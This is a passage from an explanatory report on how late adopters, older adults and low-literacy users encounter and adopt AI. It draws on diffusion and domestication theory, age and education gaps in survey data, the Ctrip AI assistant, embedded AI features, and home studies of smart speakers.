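# How late, older and low-literacy users take up AI, and what protects or exposes them

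## Adoption, exposure and the groups in question

Communication researchers, gerontologists, fraud investigators and AI safety researchers all study how artificial intelligence (AI) reaches late adopters, older people and people with low literacy, and whether the way it reaches them makes them safer or less safe. They mostly do not read one another's work. Someone may install a chatbot, encounter AI in a search engine they have used for years, or ask a daughter to put a question to it. People who never use AI may still answer a call from a fraudster who does.

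Diffusion research measures who takes up a technology and when, while domestication research examines how people then use it in their homes. Harm is a side issue in both bodies of theory, so this report also needs the concept of exposure, which means being within reach of a harm whether or not one uses the technology that causes it.

### How innovations spread

The standard account of how innovations spread comes from Everett Rogers, an American communication scholar. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) defines diffusion as the process by which people communicate an innovation through certain channels, over time, within a social system. The book's third edition (Rogers, 1983) plots adoption in two ways. The number of people who take up an innovation each year forms a bell-shaped curve, and the cumulative total forms an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

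Rogers explained the S-shaped curve of adoption by analogy with learning, where each trial adds an amount proportional to what the learner already knows multiplied by what is left to learn. For a technology with N adopters out of a possible M, the speed of adoption is then proportional to N(M − N). Adoption is slow at first because few people can pass the word along, fastest when half have adopted, and slow again near the end because few remain to hear it. This rule yields a logistic curve, which is close to the cumulative normal curve that Rogers used. He placed the take-off between about 10 and 25 percent adoption, when talk among peers takes over, and thought it was probably impossible to stop the spread after that.

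Rogers divided the bell curve of adoption dates into categories by standard deviations from the average date. A standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their average. Innovators, the first 2.5 percent, adopt more than two standard deviations before the average date. Early adopters, the next 13.5 percent, adopt between two and one standard deviations before it, and are the people whom neighbours consult. The early majority (34 percent) adopt in the last standard deviation before the average date, and the late majority (34 percent) in the first one after it. The remaining 16 percent, who adopt more than one standard deviation late, are "laggards".

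These percentages follow from the shape of the curve, so they hold for any innovation that everybody eventually adopts on a bell-shaped schedule, whether that takes three years or thirty. When adoption is fast, a laggard may have waited only a little longer than the neighbours. The scheme also works only once adoption is complete, and Rogers conceded that it has no place for people who never adopt. This makes it difficult to apply to generative AI, which produces text, speech or images. About a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union used generative AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026). Nobody can calculate an average adoption date at that stage. If a late adopter is someone who takes up a technology after most others in the same society have, a society where only a third of people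 use it has no late adopters yet, though some people may turn out to be late.

### What Rogers held against his own field

Rogers sharply criticised the research his book summarises for its "pro-innovation bias". Most diffusion studies, he complained, imply that everyone should adopt the innovation, quickly and without altering it. He attributed this partly to funding, since agencies that promote innovations pay for much of the research, and partly to method, since failed innovations leave much less evidence to study than successful ones. In his most disturbing example, multinational companies drew on diffusion research in the 1950s and 1960s to advertise bottle feeding in poor countries, where it led to infant deaths from diarrhoea. By the late 1970s diffusion researchers were working out how to persuade parents to return to breastfeeding. A study of how to get older people to use chatbots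 has the same bias, because it assumes that they should use them.

His second complaint is that researchers tend to blame late adopters for adopting late, on the principle that "if the shoe doesn't fit, there's something wrong with your foot". Rogers cites a job-training programme in Chicago that lectured unemployed men on punctuality, with little effect. Two psychologists found that only a quarter of the trainees owned an alarm clock or a watch and advised the programme to hand out clocks, but it declined. He saw the same habit harm farmers. Advisers stopped visiting those they thought resistant to change, who then adopted even later because they had no advice. These farmers had often been right to hold back, because the innovation suited bigger farms or because they could not afford a failure. Rogers admitted that "laggard" is a bad name but kept it because he expected any replacement to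 sound just as bad before long.

The people who most need an innovation are generally the last to get it, which Rogers called the innovativeness-needs paradox. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, a health worker spent two years urging some two hundred families to boil their drinking water, and persuaded eleven. According to Rogers, the poorest women had the least time to talk to her and thought she was a snooper. Family planning programmes showed a similar pattern, reaching well-off couples with small families first. This happens partly because promoters start with whoever is easiest to convince, and Rogers thought they could reverse the order if they chose to.

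The paradox is slightly at odds with his first complaint, because somebody has to decide who "needs" the innovation. The poor parents in the family planning example regarded sons as farm labour and did not agree that they needed fewer. With AI, too, it matters whose estimate of need a programme relies on.

### What happens after the purchase

Domestication theory covers what happens from roughly the point of adoption, where a diffusion count stops. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (1992), in *Consuming Technologies*, described the household as a "moral economy", a unit that takes goods from the market and gives them a use and a meaning according to its own values. The theory's name compares this process to taming a wild animal. They named four overlapping phases, which Haddon (2007) defines most plainly in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*. Appropriation is how the household manages the technology's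 entry. Objectification is how people find it a place, both physical and symbolic. Incorporation is how they fit it into their routines and their time. Conversion is how they display it to outsiders and so convey something about themselves.

Suppose a son gives his widowed mother a smart speaker. The gift, and the argument about whether she wants it, belong to appropriation. Its spot on the kitchen counter is objectification, and asking it for the weather every morning is incorporation. When she shows it off to a neighbour, or puts it in a cupboard before the neighbour calls, that is conversion. (Anyone going on to the literature should know that Haddon (2011), in *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies*, attaches the two middle names the other way round.)

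An adoption count includes the speaker as one unit, whether or not anyone keeps using it. Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, followed four early buyers of CD-i, a multimedia disc player that Philips launched in the early 1990s. Within six months, two of them had abandoned the machine or passed it on. Four people are too few to estimate a rate, but a sales count would have included all four. Sprenger (2016), in *An Examination of the Reasons for Late Adoption of Innovative Consumer Technology*, ran two focus groups with late adopters of smartphones and found a less extreme gap between ownership and use, with people who owned the phone but used few of its apps.

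Counts of AI users also miss the help people get from others. Domestication researchers use the term "warm experts" for helpers, the relatives and friends who set up a technology and explain it. If a man's granddaughter puts his questions to a chatbot, which researchers call proxy use, he may truthfully answer in a survey that he does not use AI. Haddon also points out that two people can give the same survey answer for quite different reasons, which only a longer conversation brings out.

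The method is slow and small in scale. Haddon's own studies each took about a year, and the first British project covered twenty families. He also concedes that domestication researchers have paid less attention to the consequences of a technology than to how people manage it, which is a considerable gap for questions of safety. AI adds another problem when it arrives in an update to a search engine or messaging app, because the household has already had the product for years and has no moment of entry at which to argue about the new features.

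### Three digital divides

Inequality researchers distinguish three digital divides. The first is in access to devices, connections and accounts. The second is in skills and use, or what people can do with a technology and what they actually do with it. The third is in outcomes, or who ends up better or worse off for having used it. According to Watanabe's summary of their 2003 argument, Van Dijk and Hacker expected gaps in physical access to narrow as nearly everyone got connected, and gaps in skills and usage to grow.

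Watanabe's own figures give some support to the hopeful half of that forecast. He compared generative AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in whichever earlier year a similar share of the population was online. The median gap between people with high and low completed education was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. The sample leaves out most countries where the internet spread early. The survey also asked only whether someone had used AI in the past three months, so it doesn't distinguish people who tried it once from people who run a business with it.

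Outcomes need to be measured separately from adoption, as an old farming study in Rogers shows. Three practices for growing corn (fertiliser, hybrid seed and closer planting) worked as a set. A farmer who planted more closely without the other two harvested less than one who had changed nothing. Of 107 Mississippi farmers, 8 percent were using a combination that failed, yet any survey would have counted them as adopters. Someone who asks a chatbot about a suspicious message and gets false reassurance is in much the same position, because they use the technology and are worse off for it.

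### Late, old, or a poor reader

Public discussion often runs late adopters, older people and people with low literacy together. They are different groups, defined by different things.

Late adoption describes when someone takes up a particular innovation. Sprenger describes his father, who does not email or text and only recently got a mobile phone, but who reads widely and always had the best television and a sophisticated audio system. Jahanmir (2016) concluded in *Three Essays on Entrepreneurship and Innovation* that late adopters turn up in any demographic or social group. For example, a 38-year-old accountant who reads contracts all day might first open a chatbot when her firm insists on it, after everyone she knows has one. She is a late adopter, though she is neither old nor a poor reader.

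Researchers define old age in years but disagree on where it starts; 60 and 65 are common choices. The European survey behind Watanabe's figures covers nobody over 74. A retired engineer of 76 who signed up for ChatGPT in the week of its release, in November 2022, is old but is neither a late adopter nor a low-literacy user. Earlier research also does not justify using age as a stand-in for late adoption. Of 228 studies that Rogers tallied, about half found no link between age and early adoption, 33 percent found that earlier adopters were older, and 19 percent found that they were younger. That tally ends in 1968 and includes many studies of farmers, so it cannot settle how age relates to AI adoption.

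Low literacy means difficulty in reading and writing everyday text, such as a bank letter, a form or a message from the school. Rogers found that earlier adopters were more often literate, so there is better reason to associate late adoption with low literacy than with age. But this is a tendency across groups, and it is a weak guide to when a particular person adopts. For example, a 24-year-old courier who struggles with written messages may have talked to his phone's assistant since the day he got the phone.

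Education level is a poor measure of reading ability. In Czechia, Estonia, Lithuania and Latvia, people with low completed education used generative AI more than the population as a whole, probably because, as Watanabe suggests, many of them are teenagers who have not finished school. AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI systems are, how they work and where they fail, is also distinct from reading ability, and many fluent readers have none.

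The three groups overlap. An 80-year-old who struggles to read and got their first smartphone last year, long after their neighbours, belongs to all three. If a study recruits only people like this, researchers cannot tell which characteristic protected or exposed them.

### Chatbots, agents and people who use neither

A chatbot replies to what someone types or says, and the person decides what to do next. An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as browsing, filling in forms, buying things or bargaining with a seller. Many products in 2026 do both, so the distinction depends more on the task than on the product. It matters because a person can doubt a chatbot's bad advice or mention it to a friend before acting on it, while an agent may have paid before anyone checks.

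People can be exposed to AI without adopting it, most clearly in AI-enabled fraud, where the offender is the one using AI. A woman with a landline and no computer can still get a call in what sounds like her grandson's voice. Not using AI spares her a chatbot's mistakes but does not protect her from the call. The paths below differ in who decides to use the AI, and on the last one the person it reaches has no say.

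| Adoption path | Who lets the AI in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | The user | A man installs a chatbot and speaks to it because reading is hard |
| Inside another product (embedded AI) | The company behind the product | A search engine puts an AI answer above its links |
| Through a helper | A relative, friend or worker | A daughter asks a chatbot about her father's pension letter |
| By delegating tasks to an agent | The user, who then hands over the steps | An agent chooses and pays for a train ticket |
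| None: exposure without adoption | Somebody else, possibly an offender | A fraudster rings a landline with an imitated voice |

Each row describes an episode, and one person can experience several. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may read an AI answer in a search engine without realizing AI wrote it, and answer a fraudster's call the same day.

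## Who chooses AI and who meets it inside other products

In the United States, chatbot use is still most common among adults under 50. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Among those aged 18 to 29, 66 percent ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, compared with 61 percent at ages 30 to 49, 42 percent at 50 to 64, and 23 percent at 65 and over.

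Older people who use chatbots tend to use them less often and less confidently than younger users. Seven percent of people aged 65 and over use one daily, compared with 31 percent of the youngest group. Six percent of everyone aged 65 and over, including the 77 percent who never use a chatbot, say they are extremely or very confident with them. Among users alone, about a quarter of the oldest group and nearly half of the youngest say so.

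In 2024 Pew found that 55 percent of the youngest group and 12 percent of the oldest had used chatbots. The gap was 43 points in both surveys, although use among the oldest nearly doubled. The comparison is loose because Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and the question was whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. People who had tried a chatbot and given it up before the 2024 survey should have said yes to the old question but would probably say no to the new one. If there are many of them, use has grown somewhat more than the figures suggest.

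### Refusal or exclusion

In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 51 percent of American adults don't use chatbots. They asked the non-users in their survey about five possible reasons. Sixty percent called lack of interest a major reason, 54 percent worry about personal information, 45 percent distrust of the answers, 29 percent not knowing how to use a chatbot, and 3 percent fear of other people's judgement. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start using one within a year.

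Respondents could give several reasons for not using chatbots. Counting minor reasons, 83 percent of non-users cited lack of interest and 55 percent cited not knowing how. Those shares add up to 138 percent, so at least 38 percent of non-users must have given both reasons. No doubt many non-users have considered chatbots and declined, but someone who doesn't know how to use one may have only a vague idea of what it would do for them, so their lack of interest is weak evidence of a considered refusal.

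Some older people have not decided against using chatbots because they have never heard of them. Pew Research Center found that 70 percent of people aged 65 and over had heard at least a little about chatbots, while the other 30 percent had heard nothing or did not answer. If none of that 30 percent use chatbots, they account for nearly two-fifths of the non-users in that age group.

Lack of need also explains little of the age gap. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied browsing on home computers in a large panel of American households. They measured how much of each household's browsing time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. Wikipedia and a homework site scored high on this measure, while Facebook and a weather site scored low. The share was 11.7 percent for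 young households and only slightly lower, 9.9 percent, for old ones. By the end of 2024, 24.1 percent of the young households had visited ChatGPT at least once, compared with 10.6 percent of the old.

Gottfried and colleagues do not break the reasons down by age. A South Korean government survey did, and Lee (2026) compares it with the American one in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, whose title asks whether American non-users are refusing chatbots or being shut out. Of the 50,750 people surveyed in South Korea, all aged three and over, 55.5 percent did not use generative AI. About half of those non-users said they had no interest or no need, but 25.3 percent of non-users in their sixties and 26.1 percent of those aged 70 and over said they did not know how. Help from a grandchild or a library class might remove that obstacle. Lee also points out that the American analysis gives no figures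 by education or income, where exclusion would be easiest to see.

Surveys that ask people why they do not use AI cannot settle whether they chose not to or were shut out, because people who feel shut out of something often say they never wanted it. A more informative test would be to make an AI tool easier to reach and see who still does not use it. A Chinese travel company has done something close to this, described below.

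### Four answers to one question

Surveys from 2025 put the share of older Americans who use AI at 19, 30, 55 and about 80 percent. The figures differ mainly because the pollsters counted different things.

The highest figure comes from AARP, an American interest group for people aged 50 and over. Its *Navigating the World of AI* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people of that age have used some form of AI. Of the 1,148 people over 50 surveyed, 48 percent used predictive text and auto-correction, 36 percent used virtual assistants and 32 percent used voice-to-text. Someone who uses predictive text but has never opened a chatbot would therefore count as an AI user in this survey but not in the Pew survey.

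Later that year AARP ran another survey with a narrower measure and got 30 percent, up from 18 percent in 2024. Only 19 percent used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 59 percent said they had no interest in them. Both surveys were online, so they missed people who don't use the internet, which probably pushes the figures up a little.

The 55 percent comes from the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, which surveyed 2,883 people aged 50 to 97 online and by telephone in February 2025 for *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI*. The questionnaire listed Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant as AI that people speak to, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as AI that they type to. Robin Brewer, a researcher on the poll, explained in an article for the University of Michigan School of Information (2025) that half of the respondents had used a voice assistant in the past year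 and one in four had used a chatbot. The chatbot figure is close to what Pew found among older adults.

The narrow counts are right for measuring who has chosen to use a chatbot, while a broad count suits measuring who is in contact with AI. The broad count is limited, though, because people can only report the AI they recognise.

### Why a gap widens before it closes

A 43-point gap may be a delay rather than a lasting division. Simple arithmetic shows why the two are hard to tell apart while a technology is still spreading.

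Suppose two groups follow the same S-shaped logistic curve, with the second group d years behind the first. Let k be the growth rate, and let t be the number of years since half of the early group had adopted. The shares of each group using the technology are

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−kt)) and p₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − d))).

The gap grows while the early group's share, p₁, is rising faster than the late group's share, p₂. A logistic curve has slope kp(1 − p), so the gap stops growing when p₁(1 − p₁) = p₂(1 − p₂). Since the two shares differ, this requires p₂ = 1 − p₁, which means the early group is as far above one half as the late group is below it. This happens at t = d/2, and substituting that into the two formulas gives a largest gap of tanh(kd/4), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With k = 0.5 a year and d = 4 years, the largest gap is tanh(0.5), or about 46 percentage points.

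| Years since half the early group adopted | Early group | Late group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 5% | 1% | 4 | 7.1 |
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 22 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 73% | 22 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 1.0 |

The late group is exactly four years behind throughout the table, yet a pollster would find that the gap doubled between years −2 and 2 and halved between years 2 and 6. The size of the gap also depends on how fast the technology spreads. If k were 1 instead of 0.5, the same four-year lag would produce a gap of 76 points, though it would pass sooner. A technology that spreads as fast as generative AI can therefore show an alarming gap even when the late group is not very late.

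The browsing data look like the early part of an adoption curve. Blank and colleagues found that between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, ChatGPT use rose from 14.1 to 24.1 percent in young households and from 6.3 to 10.6 percent in old ones. They describe a widening divide with little sign of convergence. The gap grew from 7.8 to 13.5 percentage points, but the ratio hardly moved, from 2.2 to 2.3. Between high-income and low-income households, the gap grew from 4.9 to 7.0 points while the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Two groups on the same path would show much the same widening in points early in the spread of a technology. The figures leave out phones, so they understate use in every group, perhaps by different amounts.

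The gap between the Pew figures, 66 and 23 percent, is close to the widest in the table. A gap that stays at 43 points for two years may be near its peak and about to begin closing, but the same pattern would appear if chatbot use among older people were about to level off at 30 percent.

The gap would most directly become permanent if use among older people levelled off below use among the young. The calculation assumes that everyone adopts in the end. If nine in ten young people end up using chatbots and only half of older people do, the 40-point gap stays. Lasting lack of interest, poor eyesight or cost could each keep older people's use lower. AARP found that, for most of the uses it asked about, fewer than one in five people over 50 would pay for AI themselves. If the better versions cost money, older people could still be using worse ones after the gap in use has closed.

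A gap can also reopen if a new kind of AI replaces the chatbot before the late group has caught up. That group then starts four years behind again, so some people are always behind even though each gap closes. Or the gap can shift from whether people use a technology to how much they use it. Park (2026), in *The Gender Gap in AI*, found that similar shares of American men and women now use chatbots, but men use them more often.

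Age groups are unusual here because their members change over time. Most people who will be 65 to 74 in 2036 are now between 55 and 64, an age at which chatbot use is already fairly common. The age gap could therefore narrow considerably without anyone who is 75 today changing their habits.

### Education gaps in Europe

European figures show a similar pattern by education, with the largest gap between graduates and everyone else. According to the Eurostat data that Watanabe uses, 49.0 percent of people in the European Union with high completed education had used generative AI in the previous three months in 2025, compared with 25.7 percent of those with medium education and 22.3 percent of those with low education.

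Whether that gap is large for a new technology depends on the comparison. American researchers whom Watanabe cites compared generative AI with the personal computer at the same number of years after launch, and found that the two had spread in very similar ways by education. But a technology that spreads faster is more widely used after the same number of years, and the size of the gap depends on how widely the technology is used. Watanabe therefore compared AI and the internet at levels of overall use no more than five points apart, which gave the median gaps of 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet.

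Greece shows how it works. In 2025, 44.1 percent of Greeks used generative AI, and in 2010 a nearly identical 44.4 percent used the internet. For AI the split was 66.4 percent of people with high education against 18.9 percent of people with low education. For the internet it was 75.9 against 16.1. In points, the gap shrank from about 60 to about 48. Watanabe also used the log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the high share divided by the low share:

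- generative AI: ln(66.4 / 18.9) = 1.257
- internet: ln(75.9 / 16.1) = 1.551
- difference: −0.294 (the paper gives −0.291, a discrepancy small enough to come from rounding)

Highly educated Greeks were 4.7 times as likely as the least educated to be online in 2010, and 3.5 times as likely to use AI in 2025.

The gap in points was smaller for AI in 15 of the 16 countries, and the log ratio was smaller in 13. The two measures moved in opposite directions in Malta, where the gap fell from 63 points to 57 but the ratio of high to low rose from 3.2 to 4.8, because so few Maltese with low education used AI.

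There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The comparison excludes twelve EU countries, including Germany, France, Sweden and Poland, because the internet was already too widespread there when the data began. Europe also has many more graduates than it had twenty years ago, which changes what a given overall level of use means. When Watanabe adjusted the matching for this in two different ways, the reduction in the gap fell from about 28 points to 10 or 11, and only seven or eight countries remained. The ratio result is even weaker, because it no longer passed his own test after he removed five countries matched at their first year of internet data. He acknowledges that he had seen some of the numbers before he wrote down his plan and that he expected the answer he got. The comparison also does not adjust for age or employment.

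In most of these 16 countries, people with little education are less far behind on AI than they were on the internet at a similar stage, though nobody can say precisely by how much. Gaps don't seem to shrink automatically with newer technologies, since the same paper finds that the ratio gap was larger for internet banking than for the internet in 12 of 15 countries. Among people aged 55 to 74, Watanabe found that the education gap in points was smaller for AI in all 18 countries that could be matched, although the ratio was smaller in only 13 of them.

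### The travel app where older people went first

Older users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, were more likely than younger ones to try Wendao, the AI assistant in its app, which is the opposite of the pattern described so far. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of the 31 million people who logged in during two weeks of July 2025. About 1.9 million of them, or 6.1 percent, had started at least one chat with Wendao. The share rose with each age group, from 4.6 percent of users under 24 to 10.7 percent of those aged 50 and over. Women were slightly more likely than men to have tried it, and owners of Android phones were more likely than owners of iPhones, which tend to be more expensive.

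Yan and colleagues explain this by the effort of searching. Travellers who are comfortable with keywords, filters and sorting gain little from an assistant, while those who find these tools awkward can ask in a sentence for a quiet town with a lake and not too many stairs. On this account, the difficulty with technology that usually delays people gives them a reason to start using an assistant. The requests fit this explanation reasonably well, since the largest share, 42 percent, concerned attractions, which are hard to reduce to keywords.

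Yan and colleagues warn that the link between heavy app use and trying the assistant may reflect how often heavy users saw its icon more than how willing they were to try it. The icon floats permanently on the screen, and people who had tried the assistant spent more than twice as long logged in as those who had not (797 minutes against 355 over about two months). A model using only demographics and account details was not much better than chance at identifying adopters, scoring 0.635 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding how much people used the app raised the score to 0.962. Yan and colleagues say that only an experiment varying the icon's visibility could separate the effect of seeing it from willingness to try the assistant.

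Heavy use does not seem to account for the whole age difference, though. After adjusting for time in the app, loyalty status and other factors, Yan and colleagues still found that users over 50 were about four to five percentage points more likely than those under 24 to have tried the assistant. Other explanations are possible. Young people may take their travel questions to a general chatbot they already use, and a son or daughter may be using some older people's accounts. People over 50 who book their own travel on a phone are also not very typical of their age group.

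Nearly nine in ten of Ctrip's users over 50 had never started a chat. In the United States, AI use for travel is lower than chatbot use in general, but AARP (2026) found that the share of people over 50 who use AI tools to plan travel rose from 8 to 16 percent in a year.

Still, older Ctrip users tried the AI more readily than younger users when it was free, on a platform they already knew, and useful for something they were already doing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that older people are simply unwilling to use AI. AARP also found that people over 50 say they would prefer AI built into tools they already use to taking up new products.

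### AI that arrives with the product

The pattern also appears in the American data, though more weakly. Pew Research Center asked about particular products, and the age gap is smallest for some of the AI built into other products.

| Share of US adults, February 2026 | Ages 18–29 | 65 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use ChatGPT | 61% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Use Gemini | 30% | 11% | 2.7 |
| Read AI summaries in search results | 72% | 38% | 1.9 |
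| Use Copilot | 17% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Use Meta AI | 14% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Have a smart speaker that uses AI | 33% | 24% | 1.4 |

Most people who use ChatGPT seek it out. Google puts AI summaries above its search results, Microsoft builds Copilot into its software, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. People can seek out Google's Gemini or find it on their phones. Some of the figures are small, and not every difference in the table is statistically reliable, but more people over 65 read AI summaries than use all chatbots put together.

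People have agreed to less when AI is built into another product than when they install a chatbot. Someone who installs a chatbot has decided to use AI and knows it. Ctrip chose to put an assistant in its product, but customers still have to tap the icon and type a question. Search engines show AI answers to people who didn't ask for AI, and they decide only whether to read them.

In the oldest group, 14 percent told Pew they did not know whether they ever read AI summaries, twice the share among the youngest. Another 47 percent said they did not read them, though some of these people may well do so without realising. The National Poll on Healthy Aging found that 92 percent of people over 50 want to be told whether information comes from a person or from AI, while only half felt able to spot AI's mistakes. Labelling an answer as AI-generated tells them its source but does not help them spot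 mistakes in it.

Default settings determine many of the remaining choices. About 79 percent of chats on Ctrip used a slower "reasoning" mode, in which the assistant works longer on a question before answering. Ctrip turns this mode on by default, so the figure may only reflect people leaving the setting alone rather than a preference for careful answers. People may also keep the default for any setting that controls what the company does with their conversations.

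Someone who has booked trains through the same app for ten years without trouble has good reason to trust its bookings, but that experience does not justify trusting a language model the company added last year. Nothing on the screen separates the two, so users may carry their trust over, though evidence that they do is thin. On Ctrip, 12.8 percent of customers in a top loyalty tier had tried the assistant, against 4.7 percent in a low one, but loyal customers also see the assistant's icon more often. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed browsing from March 2025 and found that people who met an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites. Some of them had presumably got what they needed, but fewer people reached the pages where they might have noticed an error.

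An embedded assistant usually also serves a company with something to sell. Wendao's answers lead to products on Ctrip, and Yan and colleagues found that hotel bookings clustered just after chats about hotels. The assistant may have steered people towards booking, or they may have been about to book anyway. Yan and colleagues leave that question for later research. They advise managers that the best way to increase use is to prompt people to try the assistant while they are searching. This is sensible business advice, but it means that future adoption figures will partly reflect how heavily the company promoted the assistant.

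Whether people can turn such features off matters most in products they cannot easily leave, such as WhatsApp. A grandmother whose whole family is on WhatsApp will not give it up over an AI button. Turning the assistant off can mean ignoring the button, hiding it, or removing the assistant so that nobody in her chats can call on it. Published evidence on this is poor. The Pew figures on Meta AI cover people who use it, but do not separate those who sought it out from those who pressed it by accident, or show how many would have preferred not to have it. One man over 50 told AARP that he resented "how AI is being shoved down everyone's throat". It would be well worth surveying people who never chose AI to find out how many feel this way and what they manage to do about it.

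### The case for waiting

Older people may be late to chatbots because waiting suits them. AARP finds that as people age, they prefer to try products that have been on the market for a while. Waiting is sensible because other people discover the faults first, prices tend to fall and the product gets easier to use. By waiting, a person with no pressing use for a chatbot also avoids its errors and keeps their private affairs out of it. Rogers argued that rejecting an innovation can be rational, and non-users who worry about privacy and accuracy are being reasonable.

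The opposing argument is that people miss out on benefits every year they wait. Blank and colleagues come closest to estimating how much. Households that took up ChatGPT because it suited their earlier browsing went on to spend more time on leisure sites and no less on productive ones, such as those for job hunting, study or looking things up. From this the researchers infer that productive tasks online had become 76 to 176 percent more efficient. But they observed how long people spent online, not what they got done, and the figure comes from an economic model of how people divide their time. It also applies to households whose browsing already suited ChatGPT, so someone who uses a computer mainly for Facebook and the weather forecast should expect a much smaller gain.

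For people of working age, taking up AI late may mean lower pay. Lee cites an analysis by the consultancy PwC of more than a billion job advertisements in 27 countries, in which jobs that asked for specific AI skills offered 62 percent more on average, though those jobs surely differ in other ways too. A late adopter of 38 has far more reason to care about that difference than a retired person of 76.

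The greater worry is that people who start late may never get the practice they need to learn to judge what AI tells them. The Ctrip data are mildly reassuring about whether they can learn to use it. Among people who had tried the assistant, the number of chats per person varied little with age, and older people's sessions ran longer. But these data don't show whether they could judge the assistant's answers. In Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, 57 percent of AI users felt confident of recognising incorrect AI information, against 41 percent of non-users, but 70 percent of users also trusted AI-generated information at least to some degree, against 34 percent of non-users. The poll did not test whether anyone could spot an error, so experience may have made people better judges or only more comfortable. People who were already more trusting may also have been more likely to start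 using AI.

The evidence gives a retired person with no particular use for a chatbot little reason to hurry to start using one. But they already have to deal with AI, because it appears in their search results and perhaps in their messages to family. Learning to recognise it there, and to check an answer before acting on it, is useful now, whether or not they ever open ChatGPT.

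## How older people fit AI into home life, alone and with help

Surveys count the older people who own a smart speaker or have opened a chatbot, but they rarely show who still uses it three months later. Several research teams have studied this by putting devices in older people's homes and returning repeatedly. Most of those devices came before assistants built on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and the speakers among them understood only certain kinds of command. The studies still give the closest view available of whether and how AI becomes part of an older person's day.

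### Months with a speaker or a robot

Nimrod and Edan (2022), in *Technology Domestication in Later Life*, gave Google Home speakers to 19 women aged 75 to 90 and followed them for three months with interviews, observation and weekly surveys. The researchers found three patterns of use. In "broad domestication", the women worked the speaker into much of their day and kept trying new things with it. In "focused domestication", they settled mainly on one function and stopped using the rest. In "restrained domestication", they experimented briefly and then used the speaker occasionally or not at all.

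For the restrained users, domestication failed at incorporation, one of its four stages. They had accepted the speaker and tried it, but using it never became a habit. The study hardly tested appropriation, the stage at which a household decides whether to let a thing in, because the researchers supplied the speakers. The focused pattern is harder to call a failure, because a woman who asks for the radio every morning and ignores everything else has still made the speaker part of her routine, and the radio may be all she wanted.

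Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, put Amazon Echo Dots for eight weeks in the homes of 13 people who lived alone, 12 of them women, with an average age of 76. The main early difficulty was phrasing requests. One participant said they tried other words when the speaker did not understand them, and "then I gave up". Another found it easy to make lists with the speaker but noticed that this meant abandoning the habit of writing on paper. Participants kept using the speaker for alarms, reminders, weather, music, timers and shopping lists. They mostly gave up on it as company because it could not keep a conversation going.

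Eleven of the 13 participants came to feel fully comfortable with the speaker or to rely on it, but they had a lot of help. The researchers installed it, demonstrated it, left a sheet of sample commands and checked in every week. One participant said that setting it up alone would probably have been very frustrating. The result therefore applies to older people who have patient technical help on call, and few do.

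Another participant got into using the speaker only in the last few weeks and thought people of that age might need longer. A study of eight weeks, or even three months, could count a slow starter as someone who gave up, or could end before the novelty wears off.

Zafrani, Nimrod and Edan (2026), in *A robot in the living room*, interviewed nine people aged 85 to 97 over three months after giving them a robotic personal trainer for physical and mental exercise. Some accepted it out of curiosity and others for a practical goal, and most thought of it as a tool. People again diverged at the incorporation stage, where some made the robot part of their daily routine and others used it occasionally. They also differed at conversion, when people show a technology to others. Some involved family and friends, while others stayed neutral or detached.

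Yet the robot strengthened people's image of themselves as active, healthy and adventurous whether they used it a lot or a little. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of four stages, since someone who seldom uses a machine has hardly incorporated it. It is also a reason to be cautious about praise in interviews, because a 90-year-old may be proud to own a robot they rarely use.

Birkland (2013), in *A Theory of ICT User Types*, worked backwards instead of following people forwards. She built 17 cases, each from interviews with an older American and with several people close to them, and asked about the technologies already in that person's life. She sorted the older people into five types:

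- Enthusiasts, whom she nicknamed gadget girls and gadget guys
- Practicalists, who choose technology rationally
- Socializers, the "technological social butterflies"
- Traditionalists, the keepers of technological tradition
- Guardians, the "resistance fighters in a technological society"

Birkland's five types differ in how people first met a technology, how they used and displayed it, and what it meant to them. To judge by the names, a guardian would refuse a new device during appropriation, and a traditionalist might do so if an older device already did the job. Studies that hand out speakers probably include few such people, because few of them would volunteer. But Birkland's scheme is based on the memories of 17 people, all from one generation. People now turning 70 often spent decades working with computers, so the five types may not fit them.

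### From fixed commands to conversation

Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, review eight years of their home studies and conclude that they had been measuring the wrong thing. They had placed Google speakers with 26 pairs for ten weeks at a time. One member of each pair had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia, and the other was a care partner. The logs recorded 9,328 commands, or about five a day for each pair. This total included every failed attempt, so heavy use, which at first looked like success, sometimes came from unhappy users who kept having to repeat themselves.

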